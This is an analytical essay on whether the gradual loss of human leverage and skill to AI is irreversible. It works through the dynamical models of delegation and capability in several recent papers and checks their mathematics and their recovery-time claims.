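Sometimes "irreversible" means there is no path back. If engineers could learn only from other engineers, a country whose last engineer had died could never train another. In other cases a path exists but is too slow to matter, for example if a profession needs a century to rebuild. There may also be a path that nobody with power would take. A firm that has replaced its staff with AI could hire them back next month, but its managers won't if doing so would lose money.

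The claim that lost leverage can't be recovered can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. A claim that there is no path back needs evidence that nothing could restart the inflow of capacity. A claim that the path is too slow needs a rate of recovery, with a unit of time. A claim that nobody would take the path is a forecast about politics, and it could become false if the AI systems failed or a new government came to power.

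*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have no realistic way to restore it. Handing work over to AI does not meet this standard by itself, because people may keep the right to decide, a way to replace the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A "realistic" way to restore influence could still be slow, or one that nobody would take.

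Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, uses the third meaning. In this account, governments spend their money and their best analysts on whichever crisis is most visible, and leave more and more of the rest to AI. Even after human capacity falls below a threshold, an institution could in theory rebuild it. But rebuilding would compete for money with the next crisis and with AI systems that already do the work, so Sahoo argues that a rational institution would not pay for it.

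In Sahoo's simulations, capacity reaches an "irreversibility threshold" in 15 to 20 years. Reaching it takes 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions and governments must give high-impact problems a minimum of attention. These figures illustrate the argument but don't test it, because they don't come from observing real institutions.

### Ratios, simple stocks and hysteresis

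Leverage modeled as a ratio recovers as soon as dependence does, while leverage modeled as a simple stock recovers slowly but fully once its inflow returns to its old level. Leverage stays low after dependence has returned only if the system has hysteresis, meaning its state depends on its past, so that undoing a cause does not undo its effect.

Hysteresis can arise when rebuilding requires some of what people have lost, but this requirement doesn't always produce it. In an earlier example, each engineer trained a fixed number of newcomers a year, and the average career lasted 30 years. Suppose that profession has shrunk from 15,000 engineers to 1,500, and each remaining engineer then starts to train one newcomer every 15 years. After allowing for retirement, the number of engineers grows by a thirtieth a year and returns to 15,000 after about 69 years. That may be too slow to matter, but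 the profession does recover.

It can get stuck if the inflow shrinks faster than the stock. Unions may work like this, because a small union has fewer members to recruit others and also offers each recruit less. An invented equation for normalised capacity $c$ shows what follows:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 0.625\,d\,c^2(1-c) - 0.08\,c$$

Here 8% of capacity erodes each year. The inflow rises with dependence $d$, because employers who need their workers are more likely to tolerate organisers. The factor $1-c$ represents the people still left to organise. Apart from its effect, halving capacity cuts the inflow to a quarter, because of the factor $c^2$.

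With $d$ at 0.8, capacity stops changing at 0, 0.2 or 0.8. From any level above 0.2 it moves towards 0.8, and from any level below 0.2 it falls to zero. If $d$ drops to 0.3, as in the scenario with the court ban, capacity falls from 0.8 towards zero. What happens when dependence returns to 0.8 depends on how long it was away:

| Years of low dependence | Capacity when dependence returns | Time to get back to 0.75 |
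|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 11 years |
| 30 | 0.26 | 33 years |
| 40 | 0.16 | Never, without outside help |

After 40 years, employers need their workers as much as ever, but the union keeps shrinking. A national federation could still rescue it by sending enough organisers to raise capacity above 0.2, so even in this model the loss is irreversible only if nobody outside the union can help.

### Who would reverse the change?

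Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" and write that it could make recovery "impossible". Most of their reasons fit leverage as a dependency ratio better than leverage as a stock. They expect competitors to displace decision-makers who try to keep people involved, so those who wanted to turn back would tend to lose the power to do so. They also expect AI to help states predict unrest and suppress it before it has much effect.

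None of this rules out people regaining their skills or an economy running on human labour again. Kulveit and colleagues leave it to further research to identify the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes "critically compromised", so they don't claim to know where a point of no return lies.

Their argument does show that the claim that a ratio recovers when dependence does leaves out whether people can restore dependence. In the previous section's scenario, a court banned the AI systems in year 10 and dependence jumped back. But a ban works only if firms and the government obey the court, and they have less reason to obey once they no longer need people. Suppose people can win a ban only while their leverage is at least 0.5. They could have won one when it was 0.8, but they can't at 0.3, so dependence and leverage both stay at 0.3. The ratio still reflects only current levels of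 dependence, but the AI systems already in place are a stock, and removing them takes leverage that people no longer have.

A breakdown could restore dependence on people without anyone choosing it. People who still had power could also restore it deliberately if they came to fear the systems. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this second possibility, because in the later stages they describe, politicians as well as citizens lose control of decisions. But before then, politicians and owners might see that they would lose control next and act in their own interest. How likely that is depends on how well they could see it coming, which can't be determined from an equation for human capacity.

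### Resistance while people still have leverage

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the loss worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. His early examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. A recent example is the demands of Hollywood writers in 2023 for limits on AI. AI also threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.

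Jedlička also doubts that every country will follow the same path. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws and different relations between state and business, so AI may spread at different speeds and meet different kinds of opposition. A country that kept its skills and unions could then help others rebuild theirs, much as an American submarine builder helped the British.

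He thinks expectations alone could change the course of events, a break he calls a "social singularity". If enough people believe that a decisive advance in AI is close, they may force governments to restrict it before it arrives, and the warning would then have helped to prevent the advance.

Jedlička's criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is partly unfair, since they spend a section on whether the economy, culture and the state could keep each other in check, and conclude that the attempt often moves the problem elsewhere. They do say little about organised conflict. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be, and he accepts that its direct impact was often short-lived in his historical cases. He notes that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power for decades or fix a society's path permanently. He also concedes that people could lose control of AI for good.

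Much of this disagreement may be about timing. People have little reason to resist before they have lost anything, and little ability to resist once they have lost everything. As a rough illustration, suppose that leverage starts at 0.8 and that the pressure to reverse the change is proportional both to what people have lost and to what they have left:

$$\text{pressure} \propto (0.8 - L) \times L$$

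The pressure is zero at the start, peaks when leverage has fallen to 0.4, and is zero again when leverage is gone. Jedlička would then be right about the middle of the process, and Kulveit and colleagues about its end. The middle lasts long enough for people to organise if leverage falls over twenty years, but they may hardly notice it if leverage is a pure ratio that collapses in a single year.

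### A model in which learning requires skill

Some researchers have published equations for the loss of human capability. Capability is only part of the capacity that leverage requires, but these models are worth checking for what they imply about recovery. All the checks below are new calculations from those equations.

*The enrichment paradox* describes capability $H$, from 0 to 1, with

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

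The first term represents learning. People learn at a speed set by $\alpha$, faster if they already have some skill ($H + \varepsilon$) and more slowly as they approach mastery ($1-H$). They learn only from the tasks they do themselves, so the term contains $1-D$, where $D$ is the fraction they delegate. The constant $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn. The second term represents forgetting, at a speed set by $\beta$.

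Delegation has its own equation. If everyone delegates to the same extent, it simplifies to

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\gamma(K-H) + \delta D\right]$$

People delegate more when the AI's capability $K$ exceeds their own and when others delegate. The strengths of these two motives are $\gamma$ and $\delta$, respectively. Although the paper calls $D$ a rate, it is a fraction that behaves as a stock.

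As long as $K$ is below 1, the model has two stable states, one in which people have full capability and delegate nothing, and another in which they have no capability and delegate everything. Which one a society reaches depends on where it starts, so the model has hysteresis.

### The threshold at 0.85

*The enrichment paradox* reports that human capability collapses once $K$ passes about 0.85. People in the simulations keep more than 80% of full capability when $K$ is 0.80 or less, but about 16% when it is 0.90. The paper estimates $K$ for AI systems by comparing their scores on four professional tests with those of human experts. It puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and later systems above 0.9, though it treats these values as upper bounds.

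In the two equations, full human capability remains stable until $K$ reaches 1. The 0.85 threshold comes from simulations of 100 people with random variation, who initially have a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. The paper attributes the collapse below 1 to that randomness, but the starting point also matters. With no randomness and $K$ at 0.85, a society that starts at $H = 0.8$ and $D = 0.1$ moves to complete delegation, while one that starts at $H = 0.95$ and $D = 0.02$ reaches full capability. The first society is slightly worse at its work than the AI, so it delegates more, practises less and falls further behind.

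The researchers call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact", and say that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the existence of two stable states.

Even those rates are hard to compare because their units differ. The paper estimates $\beta$ as 0.047 per session for students, 0.02 per week for endoscopists, 0.01 per month for people who use satellite navigation and 0.002 per month for pilots, and gives their range as a factor of about 25. Converted to a monthly rate, the endoscopists' figure is about 0.087, which is 43 times the pilots' rate, not the 10 times obtained by ignoring the units. The students' rate can't be converted without knowing the time between sessions. If they were a week apart, the range would be a factor of about 100. A modeller also can't use any of these rates in the equation unless $\alpha$ has the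 same unit of time.

### How long recovery takes

*The enrichment paradox* claims that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. In the supplement's supporting calculation, people who start with no capability and stop using AI altogether need about 2,000 time units to reach a capability of 0.5, given $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

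With $D = 0$ the forgetting term disappears, and integrating what remains gives the exact time from 0 to 0.5:

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For the supplement's values, this is $\ln(102)/0.0505$, or about 92 units. The figure of 2,000 is $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, the time capability would take to go from 0 to 1 if it kept growing at its initial speed of 0.0005 per unit. Even at that speed, it would reach 0.5 after 1,000 units. In the equation, people learn faster as they regain skill, so they need far less time.

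The main text gives a different recovery time for the same $\varepsilon$, 77.8 units. The equation gives nearly the same result, 77.7, if people start with a capability of 0.01 instead of 0. The paper's two figures differ by a factor of about 26, and the smaller one is close to correct.

Under the formula, recovery time depends only weakly on $\varepsilon$, because it grows with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$ rather than with $1/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is ten times smaller, recovery time rises from 92 units to 138, whereas by the supplement's reasoning it would rise from 2,000 to 20,000.

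How long 92 units would be depends on the unit, which the paper doesn't state. The answer also depends on $\alpha$, for which it uses three values in different places:

| $\alpha$ | Units from 0 to 0.5 | If a unit is a week | If a unit is a month | If a unit is a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (fits to studies of skill loss) | 4.6 | 5 weeks | 5 months | 5 years |
| 0.05 (simulations) | 92 | 1.8 years | 7.6 years | 92 years |
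| 0.013 (fit to school test scores) | 352 | 7 years | 29 years | 352 years |

Only the bottom right-hand figure amounts to centuries. It uses a value of $\alpha$ that the researchers estimated from the maths scores of pupils in 15 countries, with the spread of the internet as a proxy for delegation. If that value is per year, the claim could hold, but only by extrapolating far beyond the data. On the model's scale, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.60 between 2003 and 2022, which is almost no evidence of how a country would recover from zero.

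The paper also says that recovery is orders of magnitude slower than loss, but the baseline rates in its supplement, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.03$, give similar times for both. Complete delegation takes capability from 0.99 to 0.01 in 153 time units, and complete withdrawal of AI brings it back to 0.99 in 168.

### The trap is in the decision to delegate

All these recovery times assume that someone sets delegation to zero, but the second equation suggests that nobody would. When capability is near 0 and delegation is near 1, the expression in square brackets is positive, because social pressure favours delegation and people are worse at the work than the AI. So delegation stays near 1, and people never get the practice that would restore their skill.

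The model takes this too far. If $K$ falls to 0, so that the AI can't do anything, the expression is still positive because of social pressure, and people go on delegating all their work to the AI. The equation therefore fails the extreme-values test that modellers apply to each equation. A more sensible version would let people take back tasks that the AI did badly, and complete dependence might then not be permanent.

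In the equations of *The enrichment paradox*, people can reverse their loss of skill by removing the AI, but they don't remove it. The result therefore belongs under the third meaning of "irreversible", with Sahoo's institutions that could rebuild but won't pay for it. The paper, however, presents the loss as one that removing the AI can't reverse.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with another model in which skill and reliance on AI change together. People who start on one side of a boundary keep learning, while those who start on the other side end up delegating and losing skill. As the AI gets better, more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome, even though its help seems beneficial for longer. The cause is a loop in which people perform better with AI today and so practise less. The boundary persisted when the researchers varied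 the model, for example by letting people learn from the AI. They describe the model as deliberately stylised, so it shows that such a trap is possible but not how common it is.

### A model in which learning does not require skill

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, give human thinking ability a much simpler equation:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = a(1-u) - buH + r$$

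Here $u$ is the share of thinking that people offload to AI, again from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ sets how fast they gain ability by thinking for themselves, $b$ sets how fast offloading erodes it, and $r$ is outside support such as education. The learning term doesn't contain $H$, so people with no ability learn as fast as experts.

For a given $u$ above zero, ability settles at

$$H^* = \frac{a(1-u)+r}{bu}$$

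With $a = b = 0.1$ per year and $r = 0$, this is simply $(1-u)/u$. A society that offloads half its thinking settles at 1. If it raises $u$ to 0.8, ability falls towards 0.25 with a time constant of 12.5 years. If it then goes back to offloading half, ability returns to 1 with a time constant of 20 years, and would do so even if it had fallen to zero in the meantime. Recovery is slower than loss but complete, and no level of ability is too low to recover from. (If people offloaded nothing, ability would grow forever, so the equation can't be right for very low $u$.)

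Wu and colleagues nevertheless claim that the system as a whole has a tipping point. They add the quality of the data that people and machines produce, $Q$, and the capability of the AI models trained on it, $M$. Gathering their constants into four positive numbers $p$, $q$, $v$ and $w$, the version that they simulate is

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = pH - quM + r_Q, \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = vQ - wuM + r_M$$

Better thinking improves the data, which improves the models. But when people rely on the models, machine-made text degrades both. Wu and colleagues say that beyond a critical level of offloading, a healthy equilibrium becomes unstable and the system moves to a degenerate one, in what they call a "transcritical bifurcation".

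A transcritical bifurcation requires at least two equilibria, which meet and exchange stability. For any $u$ above zero, this system has only one equilibrium. The first equation fixes $H$. Given $H$, data quality is constant at only one value of $M$, and given $M$, model capability is constant at only one value of $Q$.

That equilibrium is also always stable. $H$ returns to its equilibrium by itself, at the rate $bu$. $Q$ and $M$ return to theirs if their matrix of coefficients has a negative trace and a positive determinant. The trace is $-wu$ and the determinant is $qvu$, so both conditions hold whenever $u$ is above zero. More offloading moves the equilibrium but can't make it unstable.

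The transition that Wu and colleagues plot is therefore a gradual decline. They place the critical level where the slope of equilibrium data quality changes most. In their linear equations, that quality equals a constant plus another constant divided by $u$. This curve bends most sharply at its left-hand end, so the method would pick the lowest value of $u$ plotted. A different relation between offloading and machine-made text could create a real tipping point, and so might a rule that stops the variables from falling below zero, but their linear relations do not. They present the model as conceptual and don't claim to have validated it, which is fair, but their main warning relies on a tipping point that the model's equations don't produce.

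### What the inflow depends on

Human ability is a stock in both models, so it takes time to recover, but whether it recovers depends more on the form of the inflow. In the model of Wu and colleagues, learning starts at full speed from any level. In *The enrichment paradox*, it starts slowly and speeds up, and it would never start if ability and $\varepsilon$ were both exactly zero. In the invented union equation, the inflow shrinks so fast at low levels that erosion exceeds it even when conditions are good again.

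Real capacities probably differ in the same way. People can learn a programming language from books, so a generation that had lost the skill could relearn it. Trainee surgeons need experienced surgeons to supervise them, and a union needs members who persuade others to join. The constant $\varepsilon$ can represent help from outside the system, such as foreign experts, good records or retired workers.

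No study described so far has measured how the speed of rebuilding varies with how much capacity is left. Measuring this would take data on the same skill or kind of organisation in several places that had lost different amounts of it. Until someone collects such data, whether a model shows lost capacity recovering will depend on whether the modeller assumed a threshold, which makes the loss irreversible, or a constant inflow, which makes it recoverable.

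### Keeping people necessary

If leverage is the dependency ratio, the obvious remedy is to keep systems dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest legally requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation.

Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. Each limit means giving up something valuable, and the more is given up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Countries that refuse to give up anything may also become the most powerful, so the limits depend on international agreement.

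Dependence that exists only because a law requires it raises a further difficulty. If no company may pay out money without a human signature, the people who sign can stop every payment, and $d$ for their work is 1. But a parliament could quickly repeal the law, after which $d$ would be 0. Their leverage would therefore rest on whatever kept the law in place, such as voters, courts and unions, which belong to capacity.

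On the pure-ratio view, a government could also let its dependence on people fall as long as it kept a reliable way to switch the AI systems off. People would regain their leverage on the day it switched them off. This policy would require little sacrifice, but it would succeed only if people could still do the work and the government still wanted to give it back to them.

### Maintaining practice and organisation

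If leverage depends on a stock, people need to keep practising and organising even when AI could do the work for them. *The enrichment paradox* proposes compulsory practice, such as one working day in five without AI, and notes that American aviation regulators already recommend more manual flying. In its simulations with $K$ at 0.9, compulsory practice raises final capability from 0.159 to 0.305.

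The paper correctly describes this as keeping 92% more capability than the baseline, but it is wrong to add that this preserves the majority of human capability. The simulated people start at about 0.8, so at 0.305 they have lost more than 60% of their capability. If the model is right, one day a week without AI is far too little, and even two days in five would leave them at 0.528, or about two-thirds of their starting level.

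Organisations also need upkeep. Sahoo proposes budgets for long-term work that politicians can divert in a crisis only with a supermajority, and a rule that people must deliberate over certain high-impact decisions themselves. The rule is meant to keep people able to deliberate, even though the AI might make better decisions. Sahoo argues that this ability wastes away without use, so a society has to accept some inefficiency to keep it. Restrictions on money moving between business and politics would help stop a loss of influence in one from spreading to the other.

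The form of the inflow affects how urgent it is to act. In Wu and colleagues' equation for ability, an extra unit of education raises the final level by $1/(bu)$ whether ability is high or low at the time. A government could therefore wait to see how much damage AI did, and the same extra education would still have the same effect on the final level. In a model with a threshold, support that would easily preserve a union at 0.3 might fail to revive it at 0.1. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* also supports acting early, by limiting reliance on AI while people are still learning, so that they start on the right side of the boundary.

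Keeping people in practice reduces the harm that a ban on AI would do. If people can still run the hospitals and the power grid, a government can credibly threaten to switch off the AI systems. If they have forgotten how, even a government that wanted to restore people's leverage might decide that a ban would do too much damage. Practice can't make an employer need anyone, though. The handloom weavers practised every day and their wages still collapsed.
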